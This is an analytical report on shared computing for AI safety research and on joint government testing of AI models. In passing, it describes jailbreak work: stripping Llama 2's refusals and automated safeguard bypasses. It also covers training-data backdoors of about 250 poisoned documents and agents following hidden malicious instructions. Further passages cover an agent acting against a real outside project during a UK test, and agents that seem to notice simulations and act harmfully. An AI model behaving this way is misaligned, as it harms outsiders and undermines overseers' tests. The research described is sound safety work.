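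Sponsors may also value goals other than use. In EGI's 2025 annual report, the chair of its council names consensus-building and collaboration among the federation's greatest assets, and its director presents cooperation as an answer to a fragmenting world. Gaia-X's founders wanted independence from American companies. A little-used facility can be a success by these standards, and its sponsors may be right to consider it one. But these aims can also be tested. If the aim is cooperation, for example, members should find it easier to agree on their next joint project.

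## Shared compute that already serves AI safety research

AI safety researchers already share a fair amount of computing, though unlike the collider's physicists, they have no common data set that brings them to one facility. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends out a cluster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, leads an international fund for safety research and uses a national supercomputer in Bristol. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of machine time. The operators of the cluster, the fund and the supercomputer have all had to turn people away, but it is less clear that GPUs are what those people need most.

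### What the computing is for

Much safety research starts from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A researcher can run such a model on any suitable machine, study its internal workings and change it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, Pranav Gade and colleagues modified Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

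Memory determines how many GPUs this takes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory, because the software must also store a correction for every weight.

Companies don't release the weights of closed models, so outsiders can only send these models text and pay by the token. Bo Li and colleagues did this when they assessed OpenAI's GPT models for toxicity, bias and leaks of private information. This work needs few GPUs, but a large test can be expensive.

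Some projects need both open and closed models. Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. They developed it on open models, where they could calculate how each change to a prompt affected the answer, then tested it on closed ones.

Researchers also train small models from scratch, usually to find out how the training data affects behaviour. They can't learn this from a finished model if they don't know what data it was trained on. They have to train a new model for each version of the data, which usually takes many linked GPUs.

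### Rent or build

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued online about how best to provide compute for their field. One proposed that an organisation independent of any university run a cluster for academic groups and people working alone, because small groups were spending many hours maintaining their own servers and universities couldn't pay engineers enough to take over the job.

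A critic replied that safety researchers had no special skill in running clusters and that donors should pay people's bills at a commercial cloud instead. Google was already lending researchers its AI chips for free, but much of that time went unused because borrowers had to pay Google's other cloud charges themselves. The critic knew of many people who couldn't use more than $50,000 a month of free chip time because they couldn't get $500 a month to cover those charges. These figures are the critic's estimate, but if they are roughly right, the missing cash was about 1% of the value of the chip time.

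The proposer worried that Google could end its scheme at any time. The critic answered that a cluster would lose value every year, whereas researchers would be no worse off than before if Google's scheme ended. But a doctoral student whose free computing stops halfway through a thesis may well be worse off. The proposer accepted that paying for cloud access should come first, but still thought a cluster would be safer in the longer term if enough people wanted it.

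Prices in 2026 favour the critic where use is occasional. At $2.35 per GPU-hour for a year's contract on an H100 and $2.74 for a short rental, the contract is cheaper only if the GPU is busy for more than

2.35 / 2.74 ≈ 86%

of the year. Few laboratories could keep a GPU that busy alone. Dozens of groups sharing a cluster might, though TeraGrid's users would recognise the queue that comes with it.

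### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

CAIS set up a free-to-use shared cluster with 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a fast network between the servers and a user support team. In March 2026, a one-year contract for 256 H100s, a newer and faster chip, would have cost about $5.3 million, so a single donor organisation could afford a similar cluster, though not cheaply.

To qualify, researchers must work on the safety of machine learning systems. CAIS refers applicants to a published list of research problems and to its own course, and considers other topics if the applicant can justify them. The boundary is loose in practice, since the work CAIS lists includes a method of detecting Android malware, which uses machine learning to make phones safer rather than making machine learning itself safer. A single operator can decide such cases alone.

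CAIS lists 16 professors among the people it supports, at universities in the United States, the UK, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea, and more than 50 pieces of research. It reached users in these five countries without a treaty, a council or a membership fee. As with other facilities, it is unknown how much of this research would have happened anyway. Gade's project could have run on rented GPUs for a few hundred dollars, but a group that needed dozens of linked GPUs for weeks had fewer options.

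By April 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had stopped taking applications for its cluster. On its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, CAIS gives no reason for closing, though it cites limited capacity as the reason it mainly wanted professors to apply. By September 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Schmidt Sciences may have been paying for their access, or CAIS may have been using the grants to vet applicants.

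The cluster has outlasted open access to it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still featured it on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. But the A100 came out in 2020, so the critic's warning about ageing hardware was fair.

### The Alignment Project

AISI does not run a computer for the researchers it funds. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million in cash, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, which are much like the vouchers in Europe's joint cloud purchases.

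The fund had 16 backers by 2026, but applicants dealt only with the AI Security Institute (AISI). It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60. The awards came in February 2026, 205 days after the launch.

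By then OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and others had joined, and the total had grown to £27 million. The 60 projects were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Fewer than 8% of applicants got a grant, which is strong evidence that researchers want money for alignment work. It is weaker evidence that they want compute, because the grants also pay salaries. The shortlist gives a more cautious estimate of unmet demand. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, and at that average the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Even this may be too high, because some of them will have been rejected for quality rather than lack of money.

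The winning projects had very different computing needs. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, which is largely pen-and-paper work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training outcomes more predictable, and have to test their method on models of meaningful size. A grant can cover a salary for the economists and GPUs for the Stanford team, but a shared cluster would have been of little use to the economists.

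Amazon's £5 million in credits still buys a substantial amount of computing. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the credits are worth $6.5 million, enough for about 2.4 million GPU-hours at $2.74 each, or about 1.8 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. CAIS's whole cluster can supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, on older chips.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK government both said that a second round of Alignment Project funding would open that summer. By August, applications were closed, and AISI said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. The fund missed its timetable despite having sixteen backers, several of them governments or very rich companies. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing a proposal lost that work or had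 to take it elsewhere.

The fund also depends on companies whose products its researchers study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that they chose the projects, and one of the winners, the nonprofit LawZero, is developing an alternative to the kind of AI these companies sell. But a company can influence a field without choosing projects, because researchers hope for another grant.

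Independence from companies doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. In its announcement, AISI did not explain how it handled this, although the reviewers and the moderation board made the assessments. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with few senior people, and a multinational facility for the same field would face them too.

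### Isambard-AI

Safety researchers can also use Isambard-AI, a £225 million public machine at the University of Bristol that is part of the UK's national AI Research Resource. The university's *Isambard AI Project Description*, which contains the grant terms, lists research that helps to reduce the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", among the machine's purposes. It also names the government's AI taskforce, which grew into AISI, as a user.

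Isambard-AI was late even though one government paid for it and one university runs it. The grant began in October 2023 and set a target of 30 September 2024 for the full machine, with about 5,300 AI chips. It switched on in July 2025, about ten months after the target. A smaller first phase of 168 chips opened in summer 2024, and Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* named AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, among the first users. Such delays are common in supercomputing, so a delay in a multinational project is not in itself evidence against joint governance.

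Early use of Isambard-AI was light. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports almost 60 projects and about 100,000 GPU-hours on the first phase in the early months of 2025. That averages about 1,700 GPU-hours per project, which would have cost around $4,600 to rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

Demand rose once the full machine opened. After a year, it had served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and researchers had asked for more time than was available in every call. Bristol doesn't separate safety projects in these figures, which also cover research on dairy cows and air pollution, so they are evidence of general demand for free GPUs.

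Two of the ten projects that Bristol describes concern AI safety, and both required training models from scratch. In the first, Geodesic Research, working with AISI, tested whether models pick up bad behaviour from stories about bad AI. The team added made-up news stories, research articles and fiction to the training data, showing AI in either a good or a bad light. Training on text about deceptive AI made models more likely to deceive and seek power, while text about well-behaved AI made them less likely to. Positive examples had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

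In the second, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. About 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models, which train on more text, would need proportionally more. The team had to train models of several sizes on different amounts of poisoned data, which multiplied the computing needed.

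Of the two studies, Geodesic's is the better evidence that safety researchers need a public machine. Anthropic has plenty of its own GPUs, so the poisoning study might have gone ahead without Isambard-AI, though on computers controlled by a company.

Isambard-AI's allocations are for people based in the UK. UKRI, the country's public research funder, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to between four and five GPUs running non-stop (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Larger projects can get 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months (*Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*). At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting the same compute would cost $27,400 for the newcomer's award and $411,000 for the largest. In the simple model of the user's choice, with a ten-week wait, the free machine is the better choice above 5,401 GPU-hours, so the newcomer's award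 is worth applying for only if the project will use more than half of it.

Neither route includes funding, so a professor who wins 150,000 GPU-hours still has to find a salary for whoever will use them. Google's free chips also leave researchers with an expense to cover, but a salary costs far more than that $500 a month.

### Nvidia's pledge

Nvidia's offer is also machine time rather than money. On 14 October 2026, the company announced that it would provide computing worth $50 million a year for five years, through cloud companies in its partner network with data centres in the UK. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that the suppliers, technical design and commercial terms were still undecided.

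Most of the capacity is for British researchers who work on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An open-ended learning laboratory led by Oxford, an open-source AI laboratory led by University College London (UCL), and Imperial College London will share the rest, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), in Imperial's student newspaper, reported that the college had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit.

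The amount of computing this provides depends on the price at which Nvidia values it. The table converts $50 million a year into computing at four prices for an H100.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustrative) | 20.0 million | 2,283 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 18.2 million | 2,083 |
| $3.53 (median advertised rate, October 2026) | 14.2 million | 1,617 |
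| $4.50 (Nebius on-demand, October 2026) | 11.1 million | 1,268 |

At the first price, the pledge is about nine times the size of CAIS's cluster and a little over two fifths the size of Isambard-AI. At the last price, it is about half as large. Nvidia may also supply newer chips, which cost more per hour and do more work. Until Nvidia publishes the terms, the dollar figure is a poor guide to how many experiments people will be able to run.

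The gift probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million, because Nvidia sells chips to the cloud companies in its network and some of what it pays them may come back as orders. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups. Researchers developing ways to evaluate AI systems will work partly with two Nvidia technologies, OpenShell and Sentry. The gift is still useful to researchers who need GPUs, but it gives Nvidia an interest in which safety problems get attention.

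Qualified researchers may be in shorter supply than chips. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the pledge would cover about 120 awards a year of the largest size on Isambard-AI, twice the number of projects in the Alignment Project's only round. Each award would need someone with the skill and time to use 150,000 GPU-hours in six months. The Oxford and UCL laboratories have up to £60 million of public money over six years for staff and other costs. Nvidia has announced no similar funding for the wider community, which is supposed to get most of the computing.

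### What researchers lack

Safety researchers want more free GPUs than they can get. CAIS stopped taking applications, and Isambard-AI had more requests than it could meet. But people usually request more of something when it is free, and no operator has reported how many applicants would pay even half the market price. For work on open-weight models, the main constraint is money, since anyone with $30,000 could rent 10,000 GPU-hours in October 2026. The exceptions are periods like early 2026, when on-demand H100s sold out, and experiments that need hundreds of linked GPUs for a short time.

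Cash is more flexible than compute, because a team can spend it on a student, an engineer or a cloud bill, whichever is holding up the work. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that many people wanted that kind of help, though AISI has not published how much of the requested money was for computing. Support staff matter too. CAIS describes large models as cumbersome to run, and its support team may have helped some groups as much as its GPUs did.

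A researcher who needs to look inside a closed model needs access to its weights, which only the company that owns the model can grant. Neither GPU time on Isambard-AI nor the credits that the Alignment Project can offer for querying such models provides that access. AISI tells job applicants that its own staff have priority access to top models.

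## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Some AI developers let government institutes test their models before release, which is more access than most university researchers can get. Since 2024, nine countries and the EU have run tests together. They share questions, translations and software, but have no joint computing facility.

### The network

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became the network's coordinator, as its technology ministry, DSIT, announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

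The members have not signed a treaty, and the ministry's announcement doesn't mention a shared budget or computer. Each government pays for its own institute, as each centre on the Large Hadron Collider's grid pays its own costs, but the network's members don't pledge capacity to each other. They differ widely in what they can contribute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes Australia's institute as still being established in May 2026, although Australian researchers had been taking part in joint tests for over a year.

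### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model they could use without asking permission. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three used the same two public benchmarks, or standard question sets. One contains school maths problems, and the other tests reading comprehension, with some questions that the text doesn't answer to see whether the model makes up an answer. The F1 score in the table combines two measures of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

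| Institute | School maths, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The first maths score from Singapore's institute was 6.5 points below the American institute's, although both had put the same worked examples in their prompts. The teams met weekly, compared code and read each other's logs. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank to 1.6 points.

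The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic ones. If a law had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK and Singapore. Both approaches are valid, since the American team estimated what the model can do with help and the others estimated what it does with little.

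### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The testers used prompts meant to make the models reveal private information, help with crimes, violate copyright or ignore their instructions.

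Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while other members translated prompts and checked the answers. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. The UK ran separate cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large, with about 130,800 attempts in all.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, within about 10 to 15%. They give the size of both models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, as 20 to 30 billion weights. That is right for Gemma 2, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion. Repeating the tests would take at least four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for Mistral Large, but only one for Gemma 2.

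Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the grades and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A single national institute is unlikely to employ fluent speakers of all ten languages, which is a good reason to test internationally.

The members had also agreed beforehand on a common format for the cybersecurity tests, using Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. This saved them much of the debugging that followed the 2024 pilot. The common software helped quickly because the institutes already had a joint task, which many users of the research grids lacked.

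### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants. The US is missing, although the cybersecurity tests used code from its institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Singapore again ran one half of the exercise, giving two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests in which it might leak private data or follow malicious instructions hidden in a file. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. The members' earlier scores for ordinary chat were much higher, but for different models and tasks. Some failures were technical, since the smaller model in particular often struggled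 to use its tools.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 23% and 28% of cases on average, so people had to read the records. One run of 156 tasks in nine languages on two models produces 2,808 records. If each takes ten minutes to read, grading takes 468 hours, which costs $37,440 at $80 an hour. Even if each record used 50,000 tokens, running the agents would cost only about $140 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

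The UK, the EU and Australia ran the other half, 119 cybersecurity exercises on two open-weight models. Each started from the same settings and then varied different ones. Seah and colleagues found that most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. In the statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt the performance of the model labelled E and left F almost unaffected, but the list of recommendations mistakenly reverses this. The UK institute's summary repeats the mistake.

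Faults in the test machines may also have lowered the scores. The analysts found signs of such faults in the records of 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A low score can make a dangerous model look safe, so having staff to check the tests is as important as having machines to run them.

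The Singaporean and South Korean institutes went further in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they agreed on 12 routine office and customer service tasks, then built separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. None of the three agents they tested did every task both correctly and safely.

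### Agreed practice and open questions

The network published a statement of what its members agree on in February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has eight points:

- Decide what a test is for before running it.
- Publish the methods so that others can repeat it.
- Set up the model to suit the question, whether that is its best performance or its normal behaviour.
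- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Report each test separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The 2024 pilot shows why the second and third points matter. But all eight points are general enough for any institute to accept without changing much, and two institutes could follow them all and still get different scores.

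The members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, or how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be and didn't know how best to test a whole AI system, with its tools and software, rather than the model alone.

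In July 2026 the institutes finished their first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers automated tests with existing question sets, but not tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The omitted tests are among the most important for the newest models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

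### What a test before release needs

To test an unreleased model, an institute first needs the developer's permission. It also needs secure access to the model, staff who can design the tests, and enough computing, and it must produce results early enough for the developer to act on them.

Computing is the easiest of these to estimate. An institute that queries a model through the developer's interface needs only servers for the test environment, because the developer's machines run the model. The cybersecurity half of the agent exercise used open-weight models, so someone had to provide the computing to run them. One run of its 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, uses no more than about 3 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $3,000. The participants tried about ten settings on each of two models, which would cost roughly $60,000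 in total.

A developer could also hand over the weights. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The UK institute could fit a model several times larger on a small part of Isambard-AI.

Smaller institutes may find computing harder to get. The network's guidance notes that outside testers are often short of resources, but doesn't settle whether less resource-intensive versions of tests count as good practice. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues had time to try only two extra prompts and two changes of tools because the models took so long to finish the tasks. More machines could probably have helped, since this is high-throughput work. This time limit is the best evidence from the joint exercises for sharing compute, though it concerns open-weight models.

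Skilled staff are scarcer. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the UK institute won the companies' trust partly by recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talent. He has an interest in praising it, but the companies have also kept working with it. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research agreement that followed two years of joint work, including model testing.

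Speed also depends on staff. When Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, the UK institute published an evaluation within a week, according to CEPA. The network finished its first guidance about seven months after its San Diego meeting. Writing guidance is a different job from testing a model, but ten members who have to agree on a method would struggle to meet a one-week deadline.

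### Access comes from separate agreements

CEPA reports that the UK institute was the only body outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing. The network's other eight members did not get access, and a shared supercomputer would not have given it to them. Most models in the network's own exercises were open-weight. The third exercise included a closed model, but nothing suggests that it was unreleased.

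In the US, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

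The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its agreement with the government, Google DeepMind promises the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models (DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*). Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, but signed a separate one with each institute.

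Two governments can share access to AI models with each other. In 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to do this and to test models jointly (UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). Bradley calls the partnership very robust and credits the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Only four of the network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) belong to that alliance.

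As more governments want to test AI models, a joint body could act as a hub, as EGI does for computing centres. If the body had ten members, five developers would sign five agreements with it instead of 50 with the individual members. Each developer would also face one set of tests instead of ten, which gives developers some reason to welcome a shared site.

Their worry would be security. Suppose each member has a 2% chance a year of leaking something important, and the risks are independent. With one member, the developer's annual risk is 2%. With ten, it is

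1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The 2% figure is invented. A joint body could reduce the total by letting only a few cleared staff handle the model, but its members would then have to trust results that most of them couldn't check. That would be difficult, because the 2024 pilot showed that institutes can get different scores from the same model.

Access to a model also doesn't guarantee a useful test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem after major companies promised outside evaluators access to their operations. If a shared site had access but too few skilled staff, its favourable results might reassure people without good reason.

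### Containment and liability

Testers often want a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who had removed them. They may also connect it to the internet to make the test realistic. UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that during a UK test under such conditions in July 2026, an AI agent acted against a real outside software project.

The institute found no resulting harm and is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic, which made the model, called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Such a search would be harder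 to arrange at a shared site, because the records would cover several companies' unreleased models and several governments' tests.

Testers can avoid the internet by building imitations of real services. Baek and colleagues used mostly local copies of email, databases and code repositories, so that a mistake couldn't affect outsiders. They could not easily copy the messaging service Slack, so they connected the agents to a real workspace instead.

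However, an agent may notice the imitation and behave differently. Seah and colleagues found at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. Some agents carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in reality. A single well-guarded site could afford better imitations than ten small institutes and would have fewer network connections to watch, but a break-in there could expose the models of every developer that used it.

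Responsibility is hard to assign even when only two organisations are involved. Anthropic reports four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's model, Claude, had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In such a case, a developer could blame the partner for the connection, while the partner could blame the developer for the model's behaviour.

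At a shared site, one country might own the building and another employ the team that wrote the test, while a company supplied the model without its safeguards. If the test harmed someone, the victim could be in a country that had no part in it. A site created by treaty, as CERN was, might have legal immunity, and the victim might be unable to sue it in a national court. The members would therefore have to agree in advance who pays. One option is for the host country to compensate the victim first and then recover shares of the cost from the others.

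Stolen weights could cost far more than damage to an outsider's computer. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model would want a guarantee against that loss, which few institutes could afford to give, so governments would have to provide it. The LHC grid's members work under pledges that aren't legally binding, which is adequate when the worst result is a shortage of processor time, but a developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model on those terms.

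## Proposals for multinational safety compute

The government institutes test models together without a shared computer, and AI developers have shown unreleased models to only a few of them. Since 2023, academics, company researchers and think tanks have proposed international bodies that would go further. Most of these plans mainly address who controls advanced AI, and computing for safety research is only one part of them.

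### Three plans from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues in July 2023, described four bodies that governments might set up. One was an AI Safety Project, a laboratory with a large computer, engineers and access to companies' models, where leading researchers would work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. They modelled it on CERN and on ITER, a multinational fusion experiment in France. They didn't insist on a treaty, because they wanted companies and civil society groups to contribute expertise. They expected risk-conscious governments, such as those of the United States and Britain, to start the project with AI companies. Other countries would join later, so that developers around the world would take its results seriously.

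Ho and colleagues weren't sure the project would work. Developers might refuse access to their models, since a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, use its answers to imitate it or learn how to rebuild it. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop new models. Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the doubts about access came partly from employees of companies that would have to grant it.

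No such laboratory exists, though governments have taken up joint testing and joint funding. Ho and colleagues thought a taskforce the UK was then planning might become a multilateral effort, but it became AISI, a national institute.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on who tests models. It proposes a consortium of developers, independent evaluators and governments. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium would decide, mainly from the amount of computing involved, whether the model needed the most cautious treatment. It would then divide the tests among several accredited evaluators, so the developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium could also set prices to keep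 evaluators from all choosing the same kind of test.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle how their proposed consortium would be funded or how voting would work. Fees from developers would tie the consortium financially to the companies it assessed, while governments that funded it could threaten to withdraw their money. The network of government institutes now does part of the consortium's proposed work, but companies and private evaluators are not members, and no international body assigns evaluators to models.

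*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most drastic plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to train advanced models. Its member countries would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times that limit, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

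Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to their proposal, and so far governments have not. In a footnote, they suggest an idea that is more useful for shared compute and could exist without the proposed ban. Researchers elsewhere could use a "compute bank" remotely for safety work, such as studying how models work internally, while its operators monitored what they ran.

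### The "CERN for AI"

Some plans for a "CERN for AI" aim to build powerful models. In the safety version, the laboratory would study models that companies had built. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, assessed this version after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and concluded that the laboratory would need its own data centre, secure funding, staff to deal with companies and governments, and privileged access to companies' newest models and training data.

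CERN's constitution appeals to people who want a neutral body. Each member state has one vote on the council, which decides by simple majority. Chatham House thinks CERN is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory because it has the legal privileges of a treaty organisation and its members fund it directly.

Members pay CERN in proportion to their national income, so a rich country pays more for the same vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that large contributors have sometimes tried to gain influence to match their payments and have mostly failed. EuroHPC's members instead tied votes on buying machines to financial contributions. CERN's rich members may tolerate equal votes because their physicists can use an accelerator that exists nowhere else. Researchers can rent GPUs elsewhere, so a government that pays for shared ones is more likely to ask what it gets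 back.

### Plans since 2024

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions that build on each other. National regulators would check the largest training runs and test models before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, the IAEA, would monitor the national regulators and promote research and wider access. Under a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries certified by the agency could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of institutes and thinks the whole structure could take years or decades.

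*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, is a rougher but more detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, the international body that countries set up to run communications satellites. Nine democracies would found the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and the rest would go to other countries and investors. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

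Forethought's plan for building AGI, which it presents as unfinished, would put half the computing in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Every founding government could switch off the data centres. Each would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model's weights, which nobody could unlock without the consent of two thirds of the founders. The same safeguards could stop any single government from taking a company's model at a shared testing site.

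Governments have recently discussed AI rules more than shared computing. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a deal on AI in 2027, when his country chairs the G20 group of large economies (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The compact could therefore create work for a shared computing site without setting one up.

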